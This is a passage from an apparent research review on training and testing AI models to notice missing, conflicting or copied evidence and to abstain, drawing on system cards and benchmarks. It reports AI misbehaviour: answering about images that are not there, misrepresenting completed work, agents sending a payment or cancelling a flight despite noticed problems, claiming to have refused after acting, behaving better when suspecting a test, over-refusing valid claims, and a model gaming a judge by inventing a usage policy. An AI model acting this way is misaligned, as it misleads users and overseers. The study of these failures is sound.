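Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, which reduced wrong answers by about 16 percentage points and correct ones by only 2. It also produced 4 points more correct answers than the fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same share of wrong ones. This advantage over fixed rewards nearly disappears when models decline more often. AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 had 1.5 points more correct answers than a fixed reward of 0.4, but also 1.7 points more wrong ones.

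The best value of γ also depends on how serious a wrong answer is. The researchers chose γ = 0.2 using a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with accuracy on attempted questions. If each wrong answer cancelled out a correct one, γ = 1 would do better, with a net score of 30 instead of 25.

AWA-RL is easier to apply than GRACE because nobody has to mark the supporting passages or write unanswerable questions. But its reward for declining depends on the agent's past success, not on what the agent found. The researchers warn that an agent might therefore decline more questions about minority cultures or in less common languages, because models tend to know less about them. An agent that finds no census but guesses 64% for Merrowby would still earn a full point. The reward also doesn't directly train an agent to notice that five pages share one source.

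## Deployed models facing missing images, failed tools and unpublished figures

Most of the training methods described so far come from experiments on small open models. The companies that make widely used chatbots test for similar failures, but their results have been uneven. OpenAI found that its o3 model confidently answered 86.7% of questions about images that weren't there, while GPT-5 did so for 9%. Four months later, GPT-5.2 answered 54% to 89% of such questions, depending on the format the prompt required. OpenAI says little about the training behind either change. In an outside test, 17 models from several companies had far more trouble with conflicting evidence than with missing tools.

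### Questions about absent images

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the first version of this test. The company took CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and removed every image. A model might then have to give the highest point on a blue line it cannot see. A missing image is one of the easiest kinds of insufficient evidence to notice, because the model has no sources to judge.

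OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer, because this earns a high reward in training. That fits the argument about outcome rewards, since a guess about a missing chart will sometimes match the answer key.

A model that always claimed the image was missing would get a perfect score on this test. GPT-5 doesn't do that, since it scored 84.2% on MMMU, a set of questions that include their images. But the announcement doesn't include GPT-5's false refusal rate, which here is how often it says an image is missing when one is present.

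### Why GPT-5.2 did worse

A *system card* is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers. The table shows how often this model and its predecessor failed each test.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
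| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks, designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase in answers about missing images to strict formatting instructions. Some prompts told GPT-5.2 to output only an integer, and it did so instead of pointing out that it had no image. The same conflict would arise if someone gave a model only the map of Merrowby's water mains and told it to reply with nothing but a percentage.

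The strict format can't fully explain the failures, because the failure rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was lenient. GPT-5.1 failed about equally often in both conditions, so it apparently didn't give strict formats the same priority. Its 34% failure rate is also far above GPT-5's 9%, although OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the scoring between the two reports.

A developer could avoid some of these errors by allowing a reply such as "no image" within the required format. Otherwise, a program that expects an integer will accept an invented one without raising an error.

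On some coding tasks, the request didn't match the existing code, and GPT-5.2 tended to build the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. That is a fair judgement of the model's honesty, but a user who had attached the wrong folder would probably have preferred to be told about the mismatch.

### Honesty about the work and honesty about the evidence

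GPT-5.2 did much better on ordinary traffic than on missing images. The results are compatible because few conversations refer to an image that isn't there, and the two measures also cover different things. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, such as by lying about what a tool returned, inventing a citation or sounding more confident than the reasoning supports.

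A model can avoid all of these and still handle evidence badly. If a search agent reads the five Merrowby pages, believes them and truthfully reports that five pages give 80%, it has failed to notice that the pages copied one newspaper, but it hasn't deceived anyone in this sense. A low deception rate is therefore weak evidence of good source criticism.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. On the criteria that doctors most agree on, the overall score rose from 94.5% for GPT-5.2 to 96.6% for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 asked for further context much less often. This made it more precise when the user had already supplied enough information, but worse at seeking information that might be missing.

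OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because each one made more claims. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, it has about a 40% chance of containing an error. With twelve claims and a 4% chance for each, the risk is still 39%. Leaving out doubtful claims would have reduced the risk more.

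The same card reports deception rates on typical ChatGPT prompts, some higher than GPT-5.4's and some lower. Invented facts appeared to increase, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms.

### A search tool that does not work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simple test of tool failure. The model receives a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports about the work, Sol misled the user four times as often. The text gives only these ratios, and the underlying rates appear in charts.

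OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage deception, so users may see fewer failures. The company says it built several other tests in the card after Astra's training finished. It doesn't say this about the broken search tool test, so Astra might have been trained on similar tasks.

A simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company provides somewhat broader evidence. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's responses and 19.5% of Sol's, and concealed uncertainty was among the categories that were less common in Astra. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, so some of Astra's better behaviour may depend on suspecting a test.

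OpenAI also says in its announcement of Astra that when a request is incomplete, the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This suits many office tasks better than stopping at every gap. For questions of evidence, though, the user also needs to know which parts of the answer rest on an assumption.

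### What the company leaves out about training

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to recognise when it couldn't complete a task and to say so, according to Data Phoenix, an AI news outlet. OpenAI presumably rewarded such admissions, but neither Data Phoenix nor OpenAI's announcement explains the method. The later system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Astra all describe training in the same general terms, saying that reinforcement learning teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

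According to the Astra card, OpenAI changed the mix of text used in the first stage of training and the grading used in reinforcement learning. It also trained the model on many examples of how to apply the company's written principles, and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI doesn't state in these passages how many training tasks were impossible, how much reward an honest admission received, or how the same model would have behaved without this training.

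Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell which method worked. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways, so its improvement on missing images might have come from a reward for honesty, better examples, a stricter grader or a more capable model. The cause of GPT-5.2's decline is just as unclear. Shi and colleagues' experiment with unanswerable maths problems used much smaller models, but it provided better evidence about cause because they published the reward and trained each model both with and without those problems.

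### Tasks in pairs

Company tests also make it hard to compare developers, since each company can choose its own tasks. In tests that predate Astra, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*AGENTABSTAIN*, 2026) gave the same tasks to 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several makers of open models. Each agent worked in a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending emails, booking flights or editing files.

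The 263 tasks come in pairs. In one version, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other version changes one thing in the request, the environment or the tools, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a user wants a briefing based on a policy document and asks the agent to confirm that 2024 is the approved version. In the altered environment, the file's metadata gives 2024 but the official registry gives 2025.

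An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that acts at random with probability a passes with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. This fixes a flaw in the missing-image test, where a model that always refused would get a perfect score.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of pairs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, against an average of 45.7%. The two leaders made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should have acted, but abstained correctly in only 65.4% of those where it should have abstained. Opus acted correctly in 76.5% and abstained correctly in 79.0%, and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

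The table shows the share of pairs passed in the four categories closest to missing or conflicting evidence.

| What goes wrong | Average of 17 models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | 67% | 97% | 80% | 75% |
| A tool fails during the task | 56% | 49% | 66% | 76% |
| The request omits a necessary detail | 51% | 69% | 55% | 61% |
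| Sources conflict | 28% | 37% | 40% | 30% |

Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The low scores for conflicting sources are more reliable, because no model passed more than 40% of those pairs. These scores may be low because the agent has to compare two records that can each look normal to find the conflict, whereas a failed tool usually returns an error message.

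The scoring may exaggerate this weakness, however, because the researchers define abstention as an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. An agent that wrote the briefing but clearly reported both dates might fail, even though giving both figures was a good response to the conflict between the Merrowby census and the medical officer.

### Acting before or despite the warning

Some problems become apparent only while the agent is working. In 74% of cases where agents failed to abstain on such tasks, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's output. This resembles the gap between detection and abstention in reasoning models, but it's weaker evidence of such a gap because the agent may not have noticed the warning sign.

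In other cases, the agent did notice the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then sent the $500 anyway. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when saying so could no longer restore the reservation.

Across all the tasks that called for abstention, agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, they acted and didn't refuse. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't say they had stopped, so the user might assume the work was done. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have refused.

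Agents were no more cautious when the task would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that needed only a report. Skill at completing tasks also didn't bring better judgement about when to stop. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. This suggests that developers' choices matter, but neither this comparison nor the system cards show which ones.

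Liu and colleagues generated the tasks and environments automatically. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed, so a few faulty tasks probably remain. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, also judged the written responses.

### A figure that the company does not publish

A search agent with working tools and a clear request may still be looking for a number that no reliable source gives. *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions in a test of business research. Each of its 100 tasks is a table with eight companies or similar subjects and eight questions about each. Experts recorded a precise value, a range or "not available" as the reference answer for each cell.

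In one case, the question asked for a figure that the company doesn't disclose. Three models searched similar sources and responded differently:

- Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog and scored 0.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range and explained its estimate, which scored 0.5.
- Claude Opus 4.7 answered "not available", gave its reasons and scored 1.

Qwen took its number from an anonymous blog, and a check of the citation would presumably have found that the blog supported it. But Qwen's answer didn't address how the blogger could know a figure the company had never published. The blogger might have had a leaked document, but without evidence of one, the number deserves little trust. DeepSeek's range could be the most useful response for someone who has to make a decision anyway, provided its assumptions are sound.

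This one example isn't enough to rank the models. Xie and colleagues also had two people classify 500 failed answers. In 22% of failures among the four strongest models and 38% among the other five, the model gave a precise value when the evidence supported only a range or no figure at all. Failure to find an available source accounted for only 14% and 12%, respectively. Better search would therefore fix fewer of these errors than better judgement about what the sources support.

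GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, at just 33%, but the conditions were harsh. An agent had 30 minutes and 200 tool calls to fill 64 cells, or about 28 seconds and three calls per cell. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, although its grades agreed well with human grades on a sample of 200.

The scoring gives models a real reason to admit that a figure isn't available. Let q be the probability that the figure is undisclosed, and c the average score that a model's precise answers earn when a figure is disclosed. If "not available" earns nothing on disclosed figures, its expected score is q, compared with (1 − q)c for a precise answer. Declining is therefore better when

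q > c/(1 + c).

A model with an average score of 0.5 on disclosed figures should decline to answer when it estimates a more than one-in-three chance that the figure is undisclosed.

A range may be an even safer choice, because it can earn 0.5 on an undisclosed figure and, if correct, 0.5 on a disclosed one. A model that gave a range in every cell might approach 50%, well above GPT-5.5's score, unless the grader rejected many of its ranges as too vague. Using these scores as a training reward would risk teaching models to be vague about figures they could have looked up.

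The rule also requires an expert to have established that no authoritative source gives the number. That takes a lot of work, and the answer can change when the company publishes its next annual report.

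## Training a judgement of sufficiency where no answer key exists

Once an expert has established that a company never published a figure, a grader can easily check whether a model answered "not available". A judgement about whether data support a causal claim is harder to score, because a good response has to explain what is wrong with the evidence and can do so in many ways. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to make such judgements. When told to act on a flawed analysis, the trained model correctly refused every time, up from 25% before training, and it rarely rejected sound claims. But it almost never checked numbers, and the test closely resembled the training.

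### Two claims that the data do not support

Yin doesn't publish the test items but lists the flaws in them, which include survivorship and confounding.

An analysis suffers from *survivorship bias* when it covers only the cases that lasted. Suppose a consultant studies 40 restaurants that have stayed open for ten years, finds that 30 of them expanded in their first year, and advises new restaurants to do the same. If 200 restaurants originally opened and 150 expanded early, 30 of those 150 survived, as did 10 of the other 50. The survival rate is 20% either way, so early expansion made no difference. If only 60 of the 200 had expanded early, the survival rate would be 50% for those restaurants and 7% for the rest. The consultant's data fit both possibilities, so a good response is to decline to act on the advice and ask about the restaurants that closed.

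*Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a test of causal reasoning with 5,147 cases, includes an example about golfers who score better with a certain brand of ball. These golfers also have more experience and train harder, so the scores don't show that the ball helps. The missing evidence is a comparison between equally skilled players. A refusal earns full credit only if it identifies the flaw, asks for the missing information and declines to endorse the claim, so just answering "more research is needed" isn't enough.

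### Four arms and two settings

Yin compared four models, or *arms*, as in a medical trial:

- The baseline was Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary chat model.
- The general reasoning model was R1-Distill-14B, which had learned to reason at length but had no special training for this task.
- The trained model was the baseline after supervised fine-tuning on 1,063 prompts with good responses, followed by 60 steps of GRPO.
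- The placebo went through the same two stages, but Yin shuffled the fine-tuning responses among the prompts. A claim about restaurants might therefore come with a refusal about golf balls.

During GRPO, another model judged whether each response declared the information insufficient, refused or accepted the claim. Refusing a well-formed claim cost a point.

Yin tested the arms in two settings. In one, the prompt asked the model to evaluate whether a claim held. In the other, it gave the model a role and a flawed claim and told it to act on the analysis. Writing a plan and merely adding a disclaimer counted as a failure. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of about 280 well-formed claims.

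| Arm | Correct refusal when invited to evaluate | Correct refusal when told to act | False refusal of well-formed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75–85% | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 60–75% | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained model | 100% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Placebo | 7.5% | 5% | 91.1% |

The baseline could already spot most of the flaws when asked to, much as other models could name an impossible statistic when they reviewed it alone. The training therefore mainly taught the model to use this ability without being asked. General training in reasoning didn't have this effect in the one model Yin tested.

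Some models do well on flawed claims partly because they reject too many claims. In Geng and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 3.5, an old model, rejected 96% of invalid claims but accepted only 40% of valid ones. In one case, it denied that striking a match had caused the match to light, on the grounds that oxygen was also necessary. Yin's trained model appears to have avoided this problem, since it refused only three of 281 well-formed claims.

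### What the placebo rules out

A model can improve for reasons unrelated to what its training was meant to teach. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that training a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Yin's baseline belongs to the same model family, so a comparison with the untrained model alone would have been weak evidence that the training taught what it was meant to.

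The placebo received the same prompts and responses as the trained model, but it got worse. Extra training and exposure to the language of careful refusals were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and the responses also had to fit the claims. The placebo rejected most sound claims but correctly refused only 5% of flawed ones, perhaps because many of its refusals described flaws from other claims.

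Yin predicted that the placebo would stay within ten points of the baseline, but the shuffled responses made it 20 points worse. The 95-point gap between the trained model and the placebo therefore overstates the benefit of training. The 75-point gap between the trained model and the baseline is a fairer measure.

The placebo also provides little evidence about the effect of false rewards. Yin's code was supposed to shuffle the labels for the GRPO stage too, but the desired behaviour stayed the same for all 1,063 prompts. The placebo therefore used scrambled examples followed by properly matched rewards, and 60 steps of those rewards didn't repair the damage.

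### A correct verdict without checking

Yin's raters also looked for active checking, such as a calculation or a comparison of numbers, and found almost none in any arm. The trained model named the specific flaw in each claim it refused, which is better than the vague appeals to "other factors" that *RAudit* (2026) found in models' explanations of confounding. But the model could have learned to associate certain kinds of claims with certain flaws without learning how to test a claim.

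The tasks partly explain this result. No calculation can recover the missing records of the closed restaurants, so asking for them is the right check. The raters also saw only the final part of each response, so they would have missed any calculations in the general reasoning model's working.

Still, the lack of checking limits the training's usefulness. A model that recognises familiar flaws without calculating anything would probably accept the Merrowby survey, whose flaw shows only in the arithmetic. On a separate set of tasks with checkable answers, Yin's training raised the rate at which the model declared the information insufficient by 58 percentage points but left the share of problems it solved almost unchanged. The two raters agreed on only 100 of 150 of those responses, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

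Calculating doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where the result of one analysis determines whether the next is valid. For example, an agent shouldn't calculate how well a manufacturing process meets its specifications if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. In 18 tasks that required agents to change their plan in this way, they did the invalid calculation in 216 of 234 attempts.

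In comparable situations across the benchmark, agents took the right route 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 272 of the latter cases, the agent had reported the check's result correctly, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. Some agents may never have looked at the result before continuing, because a single script can run both analyses.

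The 19% comes from a strict measure that counts an invalid calculation as an error even if the final report leaves it out. Human experts reviewed a sample of reports and estimated that agents had acted on invalid evidence in 47% of them, with an interval from 31% to 61%. Telling agents that they were allowed to stop had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 17% to 44%, with no drop in its correct decisions to continue.

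A model may describe a flaw in the evidence but not take it into account in its verdict. Geng and colleagues found that five older models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they identified it and still gave the wrong verdict. One case concerns the claim that eating more chocolate raises a country's output of Nobel prizes. GPT-4o acknowledged that national wealth drives both, then concluded that the evidence weakly supported the claim. The verdicts of Yin's trained model did match the flaws it named. A model that both checks the evidence and acts on the result would need the strengths of Yin's model and of Peng's agents.

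### Fine-tuning reached the ceiling first

Yin's title credits reward training, but the model already refused correctly in 40 of 40 responses after supervised fine-tuning. The reward training (GRPO) could not improve on that score, so its contribution is unknown. It may also have provided little training signal, if the sampled responses to each prompt were all equally good.

Yin accepts that fine-tuning was the main cause, but favours the explanation that the model internalised the training signal from the reward. The results give little reason to prefer this to the simpler explanation that the model imitated good examples. The lack of checking is also less surprising if the model learned mainly by imitation, although Yin doesn't report how often the example responses contained calculations.

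Fine-tuning hasn't always worked this well. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned search agents on examples of refusal, the agents declined only about 10% to 13% of questions. *KARL* argues that such training makes models memorise patterns of refusal, which transfer poorly to new subjects. Yin's test could hardly detect that problem, because its claims came from the same task families as the training examples.

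### A judge that gave the placebo credit

The automatic judge that supplied Yin's rewards marked 56.2% of the placebo's responses correct. Raters who didn't know which arm produced each response accepted only 5.0%. Yin therefore used the automatic judge for training but not for the main results.

Automatic judges do better when they only have to recognise that a response declines to answer. On problems with missing premises, Gu and colleagues' judge matched human labels about 96% of the time. Liu and colleagues' judge, used for paired agent tasks, disagreed with most human raters on 4 of 200 responses. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), agreement was lower, at 84%. Most disagreements in the last two studies arose because the judge saw an abstention where people did not. Yin's judge had to decide whether a refusal fitted the claim, which is harder because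 a refusal about the wrong flaw can sound as careful as a good one.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school maths questions without working through them, and rewarded it whenever it judged its own answer correct. During training, the share of answers the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

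When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. A judge of causal claims could similarly name the flaw before reading a response, but this would help only if the judge could find the flaw. Yin's judge was R1-Distill-14B, the same general reasoning model that correctly refused only 60% to 75% of flawed claims when asked to evaluate them.

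A model can learn to fool a judge by refusing to answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that reasons before it decides. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that prohibited them and declare its own refusal appropriate. Two stronger judges gave these responses high scores. Yin's penalty for rejecting sound claims partly protects against this, but the same unreliable judge decides when the penalty applies.

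The false refusal rates in Yin's study also come from the automatic judge. Raters rechecked 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims, including all three that the judge had flagged. One rater found no false refusals and the other found one. This supports the low rate of 1.1%, but nobody rechecked the other 263 responses. Raters checked only three of the flagged responses behind the placebo's rate of 91.1%.

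### How much the 100% can support

Both raters were also language models, and Yin didn't record which ones. They agreed on all 160 responses in the setting where the tested models were told to act, but models can agree and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models came closer to human ratings on a measure of task quality than on more subjective measures. Whether a response treated a claim as unsupported is a fairly objective question, so rating errors probably don't explain a rise from 25% to 100%.

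The 40 rated responses per arm came from eight task templates, which Yin ran repeatedly. Yin's 95% confidence interval for the trained model starts at 91%, but it treats the responses as independent. For a perfect score on n independent items, the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84). If every response to a template had the same outcome, n would be 8 instead of 40, and the lower limit would fall to 68%. The baseline's interval would then run from about 7% to 59%, so the two intervals still wouldn't overlap.

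A more serious problem is that the improvement may not extend beyond those templates. Yin doesn't document any check for overlap between the training and test prompts, and only five sound claims were explicitly held out. The trained model accepted all five, but there was no equivalent set of new flawed claims. Similar training also raised correct refusals by about 53 and 74 percentage points in versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but Yin tested no other model family.

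Yin is the sole author and had no outside experts review the work. Yin registered the study's predictions in advance but added the setting that produced the main result a few days later. The raw responses are unpublished, so other researchers can't rate them again.

Geng and colleagues' cases are public and include traps that Yin doesn't list, such as reverse causation and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones). If the trained model rejected claims based on these traps and accepted the valid ones, that would be much better evidence that it had learned to judge whether data support a claim.

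## Training search agents to look past repeated claims

Yin's model judged claims given in full in the prompt, but a search agent has to look for evidence, and repeated claims can make it stop too soon. In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) found that eight paraphrased copies of a false claim overturned 58% to 73% of search agents' correct answers, although the true source was still in the collection. Their training method, EchoSpec, lowered this to 29% for one small model. But with eight false copies present, that model found the primary evidence for only 26% of questions. It was also only slightly more likely to decline to answer when the researchers deleted the evidence than when they left it in place.

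### Eight copies of a wrong date

One test question asks what year the employer of the architect William Flannery entered publishing. Wikipedia's article on Flannery names the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst as his employer, and its article on Hearst gives 1887. Yang and colleagues added eight short pages that each give 1890 in different words. Search-R1, an open search agent trained by reinforcement learning, searched once, got three of these pages and answered 1890.

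The collection holds 21 million passages from English Wikipedia. An agent can search four times and sees three passages each time. All 1,114 test questions require facts from more than one article, and each has a known passage that states the answer. The table shows conditional deference to the planted answer for seven released agents and an ordinary chat model.

| Agent | Deference, one copy | Deference, eight copies | Found the primary evidence, eight copies |
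|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search training | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| Search-R1 | 46.0% | 69.1% | 13.3% |
| ZeroSearch | 53.0% | 72.9% | 7.3% |
| AutoRefine (Instruct) | 47.8% | 72.2% | 13.0% |
| AutoRefine (Base) | 40.5% | 59.8% | 18.1% |
| ReSearch | 43.5% | 68.9% | 20.9% |
| R1-Searcher | 33.3% | 61.9% | 21.0% |
| AWA-RL | 48.4% | 58.6% | 19.8% |

Larger models did no better. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters deferred on 63% of questions with eight copies, compared with 61% for the 7-billion-parameter version in the same experiment.

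The evidence is mixed for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning makes deference worse. With eight copies, four of the seven released agents deferred at least ten percentage points more often than untrained Qwen, and the other three were within about three points of it. When the researchers themselves trained Qwen to match an answer key, its deference rose from 59% to 68% with eight copies but fell from 42% to 35% with one.

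These agents are also weak. Untrained Qwen answered only about 200 of the 1,114 questions correctly in the unedited collection, so its deference rate has a margin of error of around seven points. On *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), a harder test with a fixed collection, Search-R1 got 3.9% of questions right and GPT-5 got 55.9%. Stronger models may handle copies better, although the agents in *DRNoise* didn't consistently check even a single false summary against the records.

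### How copies keep the evidence out of sight

An agent might read the Hearst article as well as the copies and still side with the majority, or it might never reach the article. To separate these cases, Yang and colleagues took the questions each agent had initially answered correctly and split them by whether the agent found the primary evidence.

| Training | Found evidence, one copy | Found evidence, eight copies | Deference if found, eight copies | Deference if not found, eight copies |
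|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact-match reward | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Reward with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

*DRNoise* defines these quantities but does not estimate them across its benchmark. Agents that found the evidence gave the false answer about as often with eight copies of the false claim as with one. The extra copies mainly made the evidence harder to find, because they took up the three places in the search results and gave the agent an answer to stop at. Eight copies of the *true* claim reduced the number of searches by the same amount, from about 2.5 per question to 1.9 for Search-R1.

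This may also explain why extra misleading documents made little difference in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. They put the documents directly into the agents' results, so the agents were certain to see even a single one.

However, agents may find the evidence more often on easier questions, so the split doesn't establish cause. Making an agent keep searching is a better test. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the evidence for 29.5% of all questions, about twice as many as before. But it still deferred on 55.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, down from 64.4%.

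Some of the extra searches were for confirmation. One question was who wrote a song by the performer of *The Story*. The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the planted pages name Tim Hanseroth, his twin and bandmate. Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he was a songwriter for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name as the answer.

The fault therefore lies partly in search and partly in how agents use the results. Song, Liu and colleagues report in *Demystifying Deep Search* that many agents find enough evidence but fail to build a supported answer from it, which they call the main bottleneck.

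### Losing the habit of declining

When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to match an answer key exactly, their prompt allowed the model to abstain, but abstaining earned no reward. Within 100 training steps, abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three runs. Abstention also fell in Shi and colleagues' maths experiment when every training problem was solvable.

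But the original 47% was not a sign of good judgement, because every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. The models had little ability to notice missing evidence before training, so training mostly removed a general tendency to decline.

The seven released agents almost never abstained (0.2% or less), but their usual prompts don't offer the option. With a prompt that did, Search-R1 abstained on 36.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 30.2% of those with the evidence intact. An agent that has never had the option may keep some tendency to abstain, while one that trains with the option but is never rewarded for using it may learn to avoid it. This fits the results, but nobody tested it directly.

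Surprisingly, AWA-RL declined none of the questions with deleted evidence here, although its training rewards declining and it declined 19% to 38% of questions in its developers' own tests. In about 60% of its attempts on one of the two test sets, it tried to run a fifth search after reaching the limit of four. Doubling the limit raised its abstention rate only to about 0.5%. The difference from the original results is so large that the prompt format or the released version of the model may be partly responsible.

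### Counting copies as separate sources

Agents may also treat several copies of a claim as separate support. *Evidence Laundering*, an audit that Ruihua Zhou and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2026, found this in deep research agents that had not been specifically trained to handle the problem. Its remedy was a *provenance gate*, which merges pages whose writing has the same structure. According to Yang and colleagues, the gate reduced the effect in the audit. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, Qwen's deference with eight copies was 59% with or without the gate, because the copies did not share a template that the gate could detect.

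Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured the effect without having models search. They gave four older models false claims about invented people, backed by one news report or by three identical reports from different invented outlets. A third version added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim.

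| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note that all the reports traced back to the same evidence had no effect on the two small models. They accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, so they weren't simply counting reports. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, which suggests that it responded to the variety of outlet names.

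With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 90% of the claims false, even though a single unconfirmed report doesn't show that a claim is false. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so every time.

Copying is common in real news. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 articles published between 2017 and 2019, and their sample must have missed many matches. Their software detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites a similar result from Lee and Kim, in which differently worded passages created false agreement and got past near-duplicate filters.

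Some models can't count sources even when the links between them are shown. *GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents read a network of linked evidence in which five routes could lead to one study. Qwen3-8B counted the five routes as five sources.

### Five edits to the collection

EchoSpec tries to teach an agent to look past copies of a claim and find the document they should be based on. Yang and colleagues start with questions whose primary evidence they know, then edit the collection in five ways, each with a definite right response. The table applies these edits to the Merrowby question, where the census figure is 64%.

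| Edit | Merrowby version | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate the evidence | Add paraphrases of the census table | 64% |
| Add false copies | Add pages that state 80% without support | 64% |
| Add true copies | Add pages that state 64% without support | 64% |
| Rewrite the evidence | Change the census table to give 80% | 80% |
| Delete the evidence | Remove the census and related pages with its figure | Abstain |

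The researchers use the same generated text for the true and false copies and change only the answer. If false pages had their own style, a model could learn to distrust that style instead of looking for the census. The model also can't rely on the number of copies, since eight copies can be right or wrong. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still did slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling true copies from false ones, scoring 0.60 to 0.68.

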